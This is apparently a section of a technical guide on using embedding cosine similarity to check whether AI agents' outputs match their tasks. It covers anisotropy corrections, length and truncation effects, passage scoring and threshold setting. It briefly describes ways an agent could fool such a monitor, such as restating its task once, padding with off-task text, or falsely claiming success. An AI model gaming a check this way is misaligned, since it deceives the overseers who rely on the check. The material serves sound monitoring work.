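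In a simulation of 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five groups, three reasonable rescalings of the same trained model gave very different results for which items were similar.

The proof covers linear models trained on dot products. Steck and colleagues expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems, but they did not test any. The objection is much weaker for most encoders used in similarity checks, because contrastive training computes its loss from the cosines themselves. Stretching one entry would change those cosines and usually increase the loss. Steck and colleagues propose training on the cosine as one remedy. General language models are closer to the case in the proof, because they predict the next token from dot products, and their training does not require the cosine between two texts to be meaningful.

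### Centring, whitening and removing directions

Several fixes change the embeddings but still compare them by cosine similarity. The simplest is centring, which subtracts the average embedding μ of a large collection of texts from every embedding. If each embedding is the sum of a shared vector c and a remainder that averages to zero across the collection, then μ = c and centring removes c exactly. In the earlier example, centring would return the scores of 0.90 and 0.96 to 0 and 0.6.

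Centring can't correct for an entry that varies too much, because subtracting a constant doesn't change the variation. Timkey and van Schijndel tested centring by comparing the cosines of word pairs with human ratings. It helped in most models but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three entries still dominated the score. Standardising worked best overall. It centres the embeddings and then divides each entry by its standard deviation, so all entries vary equally.

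Whitening goes a step further. It multiplies the centred embeddings by a matrix W,

z = W(x − μ)

chosen so that all entries of z have a variance of 1 and no two are correlated. This also deals with dominant directions that are spread over several entries, which standardising can miss. It even removes the freedom that Steck and colleagues describe, since any rescaling of the original entries leads to the same cosines after whitening. The drawback is that every direction now counts equally, including those that contain mostly noise.

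Removing the top directions is more selective. If p is a vector of length 1 along which the embeddings vary most, this method replaces each centred embedding x with x − (x·p)p, then repeats the step for the next direction. It is hard to know how many directions to remove. A common rule is to remove one for every hundred entries in the embedding, or about seven for an embedding with 768. Timkey and van Schijndel got poor results from removing seven in RoBERTa's last layer and better results from removing one. In encoders whose embeddings are already well spread, the top directions may well encode the topic of the text, which would explain why removing them made Parupudi's results slightly worse.

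All these repairs depend on the texts used to calculate them. If an agent processes only refunds, the average of its tasks and outputs will largely represent refunds, and centring will subtract the subject the check should detect. Using a broader collection of texts avoids this. The repairs also use no human labels, so they can't distinguish a direction that encodes relevance from one that encodes style.

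Some distortions affect particular words rather than the whole space. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022), Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues compared BERT's vectors for the same word in two sentences. For the most common words, people judged the meaning to be the same in 54% of cases, but a cosine threshold tuned on other examples found only 25%. In a second dataset, a simple correction for word frequency increased the explained variation in human ratings only from 44.3% to 44.6%.

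### Translating the score

Another approach leaves the embeddings alone and translates each encoder's cosines into human ratings. Tacheny fitted increasing functions for this purpose, the simplest of which was

g(s) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ks + b))

where k and b are fitted separately for each encoder, using 5,749 rated sentence pairs. On new pairs, the average gap between e5-base-v2's scores and the human ratings fell from 0.35 to under 0.02.

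The function always rises, so it can't change the order of two pairs. It corrects scores that a shared component has raised, but it can't correct a ranking in which a dominant entry has put the wrong output first. It also can't make different encoders rank pairs in the same order. When Tacheny compared sentence pairs two at a time, any two encoders ranked them in opposite orders in 8% to 15% of cases.

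The translated scores are valid only for the kind of human rating they were based on. Tacheny applied the same functions to two datasets in which people had rated how related the sentences were, a looser standard than similarity, and the translated scores were too low for every encoder. For all-mpnet-base-v2, whose raw cosines already fit the ratings well, translation raised the average gap between scores and ratings on one dataset from 0.05 to 0.14. Relevance to a task is yet another standard, so anyone who wants a score of 0.8 to mean "relevant" would need people to rate real outputs against their tasks.

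## How does the length of an output change its score?

The same encoder can give a one-sentence output and a twenty-page output different scores because of their length. The encoder ignores any text past its input limit and combines the rest into one vector, which a few off-task paragraphs can leave almost unchanged. The embeddings of long texts also tend to point in similar directions, even when their subjects differ.

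### Text past the input limit

The Sentence Transformers library embeds only the beginning of a text that exceeds the encoder's limit, according to its page *Computing Embeddings*. The limit for all-MiniLM-L6-v2 is 256 tokens. The page equates 512 tokens with about 300–400 English words, so 256 tokens would be about 150–200 words. In *max model size / max seq length*, the library's maintainer Tom Aarsen confirmed that all-mpnet-base-v2 stops at 384 tokens.

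Commercial encoders often accept longer text. OpenAI's *Create embeddings* gives a limit of 8,192 tokens, or roughly 5,000 to 6,000 words, for all the company's encoders. Text over the limit produces an error, as OpenAI's *Embedding texts that are longer than the model's maximum context length* (2023) demonstrates with an input of 10,001 tokens. An error is safer than Sentence Transformers' silent truncation.

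Because all-MiniLM-L6-v2 truncates long inputs, an agent's report could restate the task in its first 200 words, spend the next ten pages on something else, and score the same as if those pages were on topic. Truncation can also remove the request from a long task description, for example when a user pastes an error log and types the request underneath.

Raising the maximum sequence length doesn't necessarily help. Aarsen's *"max_seq_length": 512 in sentence_bert_config.json* reports a test of all-MiniLM-L6-v2 on TREC-COVID, a benchmark that pairs short queries with research papers about COVID-19. The measure, NDCG@10, is 1 when the ten best results come first in the right order.

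| Tokens the encoder reads | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|
| 512 | 0.461 |
| 256 (the standard setting) | 0.472 |
| 128 | 0.513 |
| 64 | 0.555 |
| 32 | 0.597 |
| 16 | 0.530 |
| 8 | 0.252 |

Aarsen's explanation is that the encoder learned from short texts and doesn't automatically handle longer ones. The documents may also have contributed, since a paper's title and first lines usually state its subject. An agent's output may open with a greeting or a restatement of the task, so cutting it to 32 tokens would be much riskier.

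### Blending many sentences into one vector

A simplified example shows what averaging does to the text that the encoder does read. Suppose an output has m sentences whose vectors point exactly at the task, and n unrelated sentences whose vectors are at right angles to the task and to each other. All the vectors have length 1. Their sum has a component of m in the direction of the task and a component of 1 in each of n other directions, so its length is √(m² + n). The cosine with the task is therefore

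cos = m / √(m² + n)

An output with eight on-task sentences and two off-task ones scores 8/√66, or 0.98. One with two on-task sentences and eight off-task ones scores 2/√12, or 0.58, which would pass a threshold of 0.5 although four fifths of the output is off-task.

The score stays this high because the embeddings of the off-task sentences point in different directions, while those of the on-task sentences reinforce each other. If the off-task sentences share a subject, their embeddings reinforce each other too. When each pair of these has cosine c, the formula becomes m/√(m² + n + n(n − 1)c).

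| On-task sentences | Off-task sentences | Off-task sentences' cosine with each other | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 0 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 8 | 0 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 80 | 0 | 0.91 |

So an agent that drops its task to write about soup would score lower than one that rambles about many topics. The last row has the same share of on-task text as the second but scores far higher because the output is ten times as long, so in this example length alone can make a mostly irrelevant output look relevant.

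With real encoders, the vectors of on-task sentences don't point in exactly the same direction as the task's vector, and each token's vector depends on the surrounding sentences. Position can also affect similarity. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) moved the passage that answers a query to ten different places in the same document. Encoders trained on documents with the answer near the start gave the highest similarity when the answer was there, and the same pattern held for the end. Training on answers spread evenly across positions made these differences much smaller.

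Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, give some reason to trust the averaging picture as a rough guide. They prove that if k sentence vectors of length 1 have an average distance d from each other, where distance means 1 − cosine, then the average cosine between the sentences and their mean is

√(1 − d(k − 1)/k)

The formula gives 0.91 for ten similar sentences with d = 0.2 but 0.53 for ten varied ones with d = 0.8, so the blended vector represents each of the varied sentences poorly. Gao and colleagues joined groups of ten sentences from research abstracts and embedded each group as a single text with the encoder bge-large. The more the sentences differed from each other, the further they were from the embedding of the whole text, with a rank correlation of 0.88. The formula therefore predicts which texts lose more similarity, though a rank correlation can't show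 that it predicts the exact scores.

Blending also makes small errors harder to detect. Michail and colleagues altered one sentence and tested whether encoders could tell the altered text from a faithful translation. Performance was 15.4% lower for paragraphs than for single sentences in one dataset and 16.0% lower in another.

### Do long texts crowd together?

Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Induced Embedding Collapse in PLM-based Models*, propose that the cause is self-attention, the operation by which an encoder lets tokens affect each other. Each layer recomputes a token's vector partly as a weighted average of all the tokens' vectors, with positive weights that add up to 1. Averaging preserves what the vectors have in common and shrinks their differences. In this way it resembles a low-pass filter, which keeps the steady part of a signal and weakens rapid changes.

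A longer text spreads the attention weights over more tokens, which brings each weighted average closer to the overall mean. Zhou and colleagues derive an upper bound on how much of the difference between tokens remains after a layer. The bound falls roughly with the fourth root of the text's length, so a text has to be about 16 times longer to halve it. The derivation assumes that the values used to compute the weights follow a bell curve, but measurements in the final layer of real encoders also showed a decline.

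This explains why tokens within one long text become alike. Two different texts become alike only if their means are also similar, which Zhou and colleagues have to assume separately. The assumption is plausible because long texts in the same language share many words. When they averaged the word vectors stored in the encoder BGE, without any attention, longer texts were still more similar to each other. This supports the assumption, but it also means that some of the crowding occurs without attention.

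As evidence of harm, they used BGE's embeddings to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. Accuracy was 75.6% for reviews under 100 tokens and 59.0% for those with 400 to 500. Long reviews may be harder to classify because they have more room for both praise and criticism, so we can't attribute the whole drop to crowding.

Zhou and colleagues' remedy, TempScale, divides the raw attention scores by a number below 1 before the encoder turns them into weights, so each token draws on fewer others. Results improved by a relative average of 0.94% across a range of embedding tasks and 1.10% on searches of long documents. BGE's average, for example, rose from 50.28 to 50.63. These gains are larger than they would be on new data, because Zhou and colleagues chose the best of seven settings for each model and task, including one that changes nothing. Gains this small suggest that either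 crowding does little damage in these tasks or TempScale removes little of it.

### Length or change of subject?

Gao and colleagues argue that length itself is a minor cause of embeddings becoming more similar to one another. They think the main cause is that pooling merges different subjects, and long texts usually cover more subjects than short ones. They call the change of subject within a text "semantic shift".

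One experiment separated the effect of length from the effect of adding new subjects by lengthening each sentence in a collection in three ways: repeating it up to ten times, joining it to the sentences that followed it, or joining it to random sentences from elsewhere in the collection. Repetition adds length without adding a new subject, while random joining adds a lot of both. On research abstracts with bge-large, the average distance between texts fell about three times as much with random joining as with repetition. Joining neighbouring sentences gave a result in between. Repetition still lowered the distance somewhat, so length had its own effect, though few real texts repeat a single sentence this way.

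They also tested how much each method of joining harms search. With repetition, a search for a sentence still ranked its lengthened version first almost every time. With the other two methods, this happened about 70% of the time for pairs of sentences and less often for longer texts. The test overstates the harm because joining neighbours puts each sentence into several of the new texts, and a search that ranked a different one of those texts first would count as a failure.

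The measure of semantic shift also depends on length. It multiplies the average distance between all the sentences by the sum of the distances between consecutive ones, and that sum grows with every sentence. If consecutive sentences are 0.3 apart and the average distance is 0.4, ten sentences have a shift of 1.08 and a hundred have 11.88, although the subject changes at the same pace.

*An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) offers some independent support for Gao and colleagues. Across 4,410 examples, no entry of the embedding correlated strongly with a paraphrase's length relative to the original. The paper concludes that changing the length is unlikely to change the cosine much if the meaning stays the same. Zhou and colleagues found that documents and their machine-written summaries occupied different regions in a two-dimensional plot of BGE's embeddings,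 but such plots distort distances, and summaries differ from their documents in content as well as length.

The two explanations are compatible. A long but repetitive agent report should lose less detail than an equally long one that moves from a plan to code to test logs.

Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026), in *Why Mean Pooling Works*, tested whether the average itself discards too much. Two texts can have the same average token vector even if the tokens of one are tightly bunched and those of the other are widely spread. Their measure of this loss is

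loss = (1 − distance between the averages) × distance between the spreads

with both distances scaled from 0 to 1. On 499,500 pairs of Wikipedia texts, the average loss was 0.396 for BERT, but only 0.018 for GTE-base, an encoder that its developers built from BERT by contrastive training. The improvement was small for all-mpnet-base-v2, from 0.117 to 0.100, and all-MiniLM-L12-v2 got worse, from 0.242 to 0.313.

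GTE-base does well because training, partly through attention, bunches the token vectors of each text tightly around their average, so averaging them loses little of their spread. The averaging that Zhou and colleagues blame for crowding is therefore harmless as long as different texts bunch in different places. However, Hara and colleagues didn't vary the length of the texts, and losing little in averaging doesn't guarantee that an off-task paragraph still affects the embedding. Its token vectors may have moved towards those of the rest of the text before pooling.

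### Liu and Shu's test on Reddit comments

*Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) has the best measurements of how length changes cosines. Liu had previously reported that conservatives' comments on Reddit became more alike after late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, while liberals' comments changed far less. Liu had measured this with the average cosine between pairs of comments, representing each comment by the average of its token vectors from DeBERTa, a language model not trained for similarity. Liu and Shu rechecked that result on the same 6.06 million comments.

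In one experiment, 20,000 comments of at least 150 words were each cut to their first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words. The average cosine similarity between the comments was then computed at each length.

| Encoder | Average cosine of random comments | From 10 to 150 words |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3-base | 0.924 | Rises from 0.904 to 0.968 |
| bge-base-en-v1.5 | 0.520 | Rises from 0.452 to 0.612 |
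| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.111 | Stays between 0.125 and 0.151, with no steady trend |

DeBERTa's rise of 0.064 is eight times the change Liu originally reported. BGE, which its developers trained for similarity, rose even more, so choosing such an encoder doesn't guarantee protection against a rise. The first ten words of a comment contain less than the first 150, so the content wasn't fixed, although Liu and Shu describe it that way. The experiment shows what happens when texts get longer in the usual way, by adding material, but not whether the length or the added material caused the rise.

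Conservatives' comments shrank from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, then stopped shrinking. Shorter comments get lower similarity scores under DeBERTa, so the scores fell as the comments shrank and stopped falling when their length levelled off. The original analysis interpreted that change as a sudden move towards uniformity.

Liu and Shu used a placebo test to measure how much comment length could explain the reported difference between conservatives and liberals. They replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, drawn from either group and any month, and repeated the whole analysis 50 times. The replacements matched the originals only in length, yet they reproduced 81% of the difference. When Liu and Shu instead sorted the comments into five groups by length, compared them only within each group, and averaged the results, the difference was no longer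 statistically significant under any of the three encoders.

They found the same problem in 575,000 answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, but this time the texts had grown longer. On Super User, its computing site, the average answer went from 103 to 109 words after ChatGPT's release. Similarity under DeBERTa rose by 1.62 standard deviations, and the placebo rose by 1.90. The direction of the effect also depended on the encoder. DeBERTa's cosines rose with length, those from all-mpnet-base-v2 fell until about 40 words, and BGE's barely changed, although they had risen steeply on Reddit. The effect of length therefore has to be measured on the texts being scored.

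Centring the embeddings, a common correction for anisotropy, doesn't remove the effect of length. After Liu and Shu subtracted the average DeBERTa embedding from each embedding, the average cosine was 0.337 at 10 words, 0.026 at 40 and 0.321 at 150. Very short and very long comments each occupy their own region, away from the overall average.

Centring can reverse a real effect. In an experiment by Doshi and Hauser, writers who received a story idea from an AI wrote stories more alike than those of writers without help. Liu and Shu found the same effect with all three encoders, but all three gave the opposite result after the embeddings were centred and rescaled to length 1.

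For example, suppose the average embedding is (1, 0). Two assisted stories at (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have a cosine of 0.98, and two unassisted stories at (1, 1) and (0.5, 1) have a cosine of 0.95. Subtracting the average moves the assisted stories to (0, 0.1) and (0, −0.1), which have a cosine of −1. The unassisted stories move to (0, 1) and (−0.5, 1), which have a cosine of 0.89. The assisted stories were so close to the average that only small differences remained, and cosine magnified those differences by rescaling the vectors to unit length.

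Liu and Shu recommend measures that don't rescale the vectors, but cosine similarity divides by the lengths of both. A similarity check on centred embeddings could therefore give erratic scores to ordinary outputs whose embeddings lie close to the average.

### From pairs of comments to a task and an output

In the Reddit comparison, both texts get longer together. A similarity check usually compares a short task with an output that may be long, and the effect should then be weaker. Suppose that every sentence vector contains a small component that all sentences share, so that two unrelated sentences have a cosine of 0.1, and suppose the rest of each vector is unrelated to the others. Averaging preserves the shared component while the rest partly cancels out. With k sentences in each of two unrelated texts, their cosine is

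0.1k / (0.1k + 0.9)

which is 0.53 for ten sentences. If the task is a single sentence and only the output has k sentences, the cosine is

0.1k / √(0.1k² + 0.9k)

The score is 0.23 for ten sentences and never exceeds 0.32, however long the output gets. The short task description limits the rise because its vector consists mostly of components the output doesn't share. A longer description would let the score rise further.

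Relevant outputs may instead score lower as they get longer. Fayyaz and colleagues found that search models scored a sentence containing the answer higher on its own than with the rest of its document, probably because the extra text diluted the answer. If an encoder has both tendencies, length raises the scores of irrelevant outputs and lowers those of relevant ones, which makes the two groups harder to separate. Zhou and colleagues report a similar pattern in search, where short relevant documents tended to rank near the top or bottom and long ones were spread more evenly.

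None of these experiments used agents' outputs, but one of Liu and Shu's comes fairly close. They compared each of 192,975 Reddit replies with the comment it answered and with another comment of broadly similar length from the same thread, written by someone on the same political side. With all-mpnet-base-v2, replies were closer to the comment they answered, by 0.23 on average. So the cosine can detect what a text responds to when length is held roughly equal. Some replies quoted the comment they answered, much as an agent may restate its task.

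An operator can easily adapt the placebo by replacing each output with a random output of similar length from another task and scoring it against the original task. Here are invented results for two lengths.

| Output length | Average score with its own task | Average placebo score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 50 words | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| About 2,000 words | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.17 |

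Long outputs score only a little lower than short ones against their own tasks, but any output of that length would get over two thirds of that score. Testing for this requires no new embeddings or human labels, and it works best when the tasks differ from each other.

### Scoring passage by passage

Splitting an output into passages and scoring each one avoids the input limit and most of the blending. The system in *Adaptive-Elbow Graph Traversal for Schema Retrieval in Text-to-SQL* (2026), which finds the parts of a database relevant to a question, splits long text every 240 tokens, just under the limit of its encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2. It then uses the highest cosine similarity of any passage as the score.

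If each sentence in the averaging example is scored separately, the overall score varies widely depending on how the sentence scores are summarized. Using the highest cosine suits a search for one useful passage, but it is a poor choice for checking a whole output.

| Output | One blended vector | Highest | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 on-task sentences, 2 off-task | 0.98 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
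| 2 on-task sentences, 8 off-task | 0.58 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |

If the score is the highest cosine of any passage, an agent could pass by restating its task once. Long outputs also get more chances to pass by luck. If an unrelated passage has a 2% chance of exceeding the threshold, and the passages are independent, an output with 20 of them has a 33% chance of passing. Using the lowest cosine penalises long outputs instead, because almost all of them have a passage, such as a table or a licence notice, that doesn't resemble the task. The average of the passage scores is probably the best single number here. OpenAI's guide suggests averaging the passages' vectors instead, weighted by length. That gets around the input limit but again blends the passages into one vector.

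Scores for individual parts of an output can be more useful than any summary score. *Query-Adaptive Semantic Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compares each sentence of a document with a query, which gives a profile of similarity across the document. For an agent's output, a profile that starts high, then drops and stays low would show a reviewer where the agent may have strayed from its task. But single sentences are often too short to judge. "It passes now" has little connection to a login bug unless the encoder is also given the sentence before it, so passages of about a paragraph are safer.

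Splitting an output into passages doesn't have to increase computation. Attention computation grows with the square of the text's length, so ten passages of 240 tokens take about a tenth as much as one text of 2,400 tokens.

### Summarising first or comparing similar lengths

Another option is to have a language model summarise every output in, say, 100 words and embed the summaries. This makes the lengths equal and removes logs and other clutter. But the summary may leave out the one paragraph where the agent did something off-task, and it will usually repeat a false claim of success. If the summarising model also reads the task, it may describe the output in the task's wording and raise the score. The extra model call also removes much of the cost advantage over an LLM judge.

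Comparing only outputs of similar length needs no language model. Liu and Shu divided texts into five groups, with limits at 15, 28, 47 and 86 words. An operator would choose limits that suit the agent's outputs and could then set a separate threshold for each group. Each group needs enough examples, which is a problem if very long outputs are rare. Length can also be a warning sign itself. If a user asks for a twenty-page report and the agent returns three lines, comparing them only with other three-line outputs would hide the fact that the report is far too short.

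## How should a threshold be set for each type of task?

A threshold suits only the encoder, type of task and output length it was chosen for. The default thresholds in popular software vary too widely to be a guide, so operators have to set their own. The procedure below sets a threshold for relevance and assumes that a person or an LLM judge reviews each flagged output.

1. Sort past tasks into groups by type and usual output length, such as short code changes, factual answers and long reports.
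2. Within each group, compute the cosine of every output with its own task and with a random selection of other tasks.
3. Have people label a sample of outputs as on-task or off-task without seeing the scores.
4. Plot the scores of the on-task and off-task outputs on the same axis. If the two sets overlap almost completely, stop, because no threshold will separate them.
5. Choose the threshold with the lowest expected cost, counting both missed off-task outputs and false alarms.
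6. Measure the error rates on later tasks, and on at least one agent whose outputs played no part in the earlier steps.

### A baseline from shuffled tasks

Comparing outputs with the wrong tasks shows what scores unrelated work gets. Suppose an operator has 500 short code changes and compares each with 20 other tasks from the same group. If 95% of these 10,000 scores are below 0.30, a threshold of 0.30 would pass about 5% of outputs that belonged to a different task in the group.

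This baseline needs no labels, but it makes off-task outputs look easier to detect than they are. An agent that strays has often begun on the right task and repeated some of its wording, so its output will probably score higher than a randomly swapped one. The baseline also can't give the false alarm rate, which depends on how on-task outputs score against their own tasks. If the tasks in a group are nearly all alike, the operator should take the tasks for the swap from outside the group.

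The same comparisons can extend the ranking used for off-topic essays into a percentile score:

percentile = 100 × (other tasks with a lower cosine) / (all other tasks compared)

Suppose two outputs each have a cosine of 0.45 with their own task. The first has a lower cosine with 198 of 200 other tasks, so its percentile is 99. The second is a vague status report that resembles almost any task. It has a lower cosine with only 120 of the 200, so its percentile is 60. A percentile threshold of 90 would flag only the status report, while any cosine threshold would flag both outputs or neither.

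### Labelling enough off-task outputs

If 2% of outputs are off-task, a random sample of 1,000 contains only about 20 of them. A threshold that catches 18 of those 20 has an estimated catch rate of 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of 70% to 97%. Catching 90 of 100 gives the same estimate but narrows the interval to 83% to 94%.

Labelling more of the low-scoring outputs finds off-task ones faster. From 1,000 outputs, an operator might label the 100 with the lowest scores and a random 100 of the other 900. Each output in the second set counts nine times in the calculations because it represents nine outputs. Labelling only the lowest scores would miss every off-task output with a high score, which would make the check look much better than it is.

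### Choosing the threshold from the costs

Suppose a threshold of 0.30 catches 90% of off-task outputs and wrongly flags 5% of on-task ones. If 2% of 1,000 outputs are off-task, it flags 18 of the 20 off-task outputs and 49 of the 980 on-task ones, so 27% of the 67 flags are correct. If 20% were off-task, 180 of 220 flags would be correct. Reviewers who see mostly false alarms may stop reading carefully, so the expected share of correct flags matters as much as the catch rate.

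The expected cost per output is

cost = π × C_miss × (miss rate) + (1 − π) × C_false × (false alarm rate)

where π is the share of outputs that are off-task, C_miss is the cost of missing one and C_false is the cost of a false alarm. The table uses invented error rates for 1,000 outputs, with 2% off-task and $2 of a reviewer's time for each false alarm.

| Threshold | Off-task outputs missed | False alarms | Total cost if a miss costs $10 | If it costs $50 | If it costs $500 |
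|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 8 | 10 | $100 | $420 | $4,020 |
| 0.30 | 2 | 49 | $118 | $198 | $1,098 |
| 0.40 | 1 | 147 | $304 | $344 | $794 |

The threshold depends on how much harm a missed error would do. An error that does little harm, such as an off-topic draft that the user will read anyway, justifies the lowest of the three thresholds, and one that does serious harm justifies the highest.

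Many people instead choose the threshold that maximises Youden's J, which is the catch rate minus the false alarm rate. J is 0.59, 0.85 and 0.80 for the three thresholds, so the choice is 0.30. J ignores costs and base rates, so maximising it is equivalent to minimising expected cost only when π × C_miss equals (1 − π) × C_false. With 2% of outputs off-task, a miss would have to cost 49 times as much as a false alarm. J is a reasonable choice when nobody can estimate the costs, but an operator who can estimate them should use them.

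### What semantic caches show about cosine thresholds

The best measurements of cosine thresholds come from semantic caches. A semantic cache stores a language model's past answers and reuses one when a new query is similar enough to an old one, which saves a call to the model. If the threshold is too low, users get wrong answers, and if it is too high, the cache saves few calls.

These caches compare queries with other queries, not outputs with tasks. The cached answer must also be correct for the new query, which is a stricter condition than relevance. Their error rates therefore don't apply to a check that compares outputs with tasks, though much of what they show about choosing thresholds probably does.

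In *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching*, Xin and Abouelseoud (2026) replayed about 210,000 requests from two public datasets, one of chatbot prompts and one of web searches. The percentages below are shares of all requests.

| Threshold | Chatbot prompts: answers reused | Chatbot prompts: wrong answers | Searches: answers reused | Searches: wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 99.7% | 11.4% | 85.6% | 34.3% |
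| 0.97 | 72.8% | 5.2% | 28.1% | 4.7% |
| 0.99 | 36.1% | 2.7% | 10.9% | 1.4% |

Raising the threshold removed most of the benefit. On chatbot prompts, going from 0.97 to 0.99 halved both the errors and the reused answers, so about 7% of the reused answers were wrong at both thresholds. Xin and Abouelseoud attribute the higher error rate for searches at 0.80 to short queries that are easy to confuse. But the encoders also differed between the two datasets, so the type of query may not explain the whole difference.

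The true error rates are lower than those in the table because the datasets count a reused answer as wrong whenever the two queries have different group labels, even if the queries mean the same thing. One such pair was "citi double cash credit card login" and "citi double cash login credit card". After a blind check by one person, Xin and Abouelseoud estimate that, at 0.97 or above, 82% of the supposed errors for chatbot prompts and 88% of those for searches were usable answers. Anyone labelling agent outputs should likewise judge whether the output is acceptable for the task, instead of using a shortcut such as matching category names.

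*TweakLLM* (2025) also found that a fixed threshold has to be strict. It tested thresholds from 0.70 to 0.99 on pairs of questions and concluded that reuse was safe only for nearly exact matches or queries built from the same template.

### A separate threshold for each stored query

In *vCache* (2025, published at ICLR 2026), Gaspar Schroeder, Desai and colleagues argue that no single threshold suits every stored query. On 45,000 classification prompts, the similarity scores for correct and incorrect reuses of stored responses overlapped heavily, and the best threshold varied widely from one stored prompt to another.

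Their system, vCache, learns a separate curve for each stored prompt:

p(s) = 1 / (1 + e^−γ(s − t))

Here s is the cosine similarity between the new prompt and the stored one, p is the estimated chance that the stored answer is right, t is the prompt's own threshold, and γ controls how steeply p rises around t. Whenever the cache calls the model instead of reusing an answer, it compares the new answer with the stored one and uses the result to improve the curve.

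The operator chooses δ, the highest acceptable error rate. The cache then calls the model with a probability of at least

((1 − δ) − p) / (1 − p)

and reuses the stored answer otherwise. If δ is 5% and p is 90%, the formula gives 0.5. The cache reuses the answer half the time and is wrong in 10% of those cases, for an overall error rate of 5%. If p is 95% or more, it can always reuse the answer. Because p comes from few examples, vCache uses a cautious estimate of it.

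The guarantee holds if requests come independently from a distribution that doesn't change, and if the curve has the right shape. In the experiments, vCache stayed within the chosen error limits. On chatbot prompts, it had up to 12.5 times as many hits as the baselines or up to 26 times fewer errors. On classification prompts, it beat them for error limits above 1.5% but was more cautious below that.

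Xin and Abouelseoud found much less benefit from the method when they copied its decision rule into their own test. With error limits from 1% to 7%, the rule reused answers for only 1.2% to 3.6% of chatbot prompts, with an error rate of at most 0.2%. A stored prompt needs at least four real observations before the cache can reuse its answer, and similar requests were spread over several stored versions of the same question. An agent operator would face the same shortage of data. Separate thresholds might work for a task that recurs every day, but not for a one-off request, because there is no history from which to set one.

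### Comparing each score with a pool of others

Baral, Ralev and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching*, tested whether models that rank pairs well also work well with a fixed threshold. They compared nine encoders and ten rerankers, which rescore the candidates an encoder finds. They measured how well each model ranked labelled pairs, and also the share of reused answers that were right, averaged as the threshold fell and the cache reused more answers.

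The reranker ColBERTv2.0 came last of the ten on ranking, at 0.515, but first on the threshold measure, at 0.403. The test converted its scores for each query's 50 candidates into probabilities that add up to 1, much as one reward method did with the cosines for a set of goals. Without this step, its threshold result fell to 0.020, and applying the same step to other rerankers recovered much of what they had lost. Rescaling every score by the same increasing function made no difference.

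The threshold measure is somewhat strict, because it counts a valid paraphrase as wrong unless it is labelled as the query's match. Still, the result supports comparing an output's similarity to its own task with its similarity to a pool of other tasks, as the percentile score does, instead of only rescaling the cosines.

### Sending borderline cases to a second model

An operator can also use two thresholds, passing high scores, flagging low ones and sending those in between to a more accurate check. Xin and Abouelseoud tested this in a cache of stored answers. If the similarity score was 0.97 or above, the cache reused the stored answer without checking it. If the score was below a lower limit, set between 0.80 and 0.95, the cache called the language model. For scores in between, a small verifier model checked the stored answer by reading it together with the new query.

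A perfect verifier would have raised the share of reused answers by up to 20.6 percentage points on chatbot prompts and 27.9 points on searches, with the same error rate as a single threshold. An existing verifier without extra training gained 0.9 to 3.1 points on chatbot prompts. On searches, it did worse than a single threshold at five of six settings and tied at the other. After training on borderline cases from each dataset, the verifier beat the single threshold at all 18 settings across these two datasets and a third dataset of Quora questions. The largest gains were 6.9 points on chatbot prompts, 2.3 on searches and 0.9 on Quora.

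On searches, training the verifier on 500 or fewer examples made it worse, and the first improvement came at 1,000. The verifier's own threshold had to suit the data. Xin and Abouelseoud tried thresholds from −2 to 2 for chatbot prompts, but the average score on searches was about 5.9, so those thresholds would have approved most candidates.

They chose the verifier's threshold by maximising Youden's J on the earlier half of the borderline cases, then measured performance on the later half. When they instead picked the best setting after seeing all the results, the trained verifier's best gain was 4.5 points on searches and 2.0 on Quora, about twice as large as in the held-out test. The two tests covered different requests and numbers of settings, so picking the setting afterwards may not explain the whole difference.

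Labelling errors can also lead to the wrong threshold. When Xin and Abouelseoud raised the upper limit from 0.97 to 0.99, the untrained verifier at first seemed to gain 5.2 points on chatbot prompts. But most of the "errors" the change avoided were usable answers with wrong labels. After correcting for these, Xin and Abouelseoud found a loss of 1.2 points and withdrew the result.

A threshold or verifier that works now may fail later if the mix of requests changes. In customer-support messages to Comcast, the share of borderline cases with a reusable answer rose from 1.0% in the training period to 5.2% in the test period. Training lowered the verifier's AUROC from 0.86 to 0.68. A simple statistical test on the labels detected the change partway through the test period and raised no false alarm on messages to Amazon, where the share was stable. An operator could similarly track the share of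 off-task outputs in a small random sample each week.

The second check can be an LLM judge. In *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures*, Singh, Wang and colleagues (2026) run the judge after the user has received an answer, so it adds no delay, and use its verdict for later requests. Their main results assume a perfect judge, but Claude Opus 4.5 agreed with people on 99 of 100 borderline pairs.

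Checking only an agent's borderline scores would miss outputs that restate the task or falsely claim success, because these probably score high. The judge should therefore also check a random sample of the high-scoring outputs.

### Moving a threshold to another encoder

Kulkarni, Harkare and Suresh Babu (2026), in *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?*, show what can happen when someone changes the encoder and keeps the threshold. With the encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2, their cache used a threshold of 0.55, about the median cosine between a query and the most similar other query. With gte-base, even random pairs of queries had an average cosine of 0.69 to 0.76, so at 0.55 every query had a match and the measured hit rate was 100% on all three datasets.

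They found a new threshold by matching percentiles. Their old threshold, 0.55, was near the 50th percentile of nearest-neighbour scores under the first encoder, so they used the 50th percentile under gte-base, which was 0.85. An operator can do the same with shuffled scores. If 95% of them were below the operator's old threshold of 0.30, and 95% are below 0.78 with the new encoder, 0.78 is a sensible starting point.

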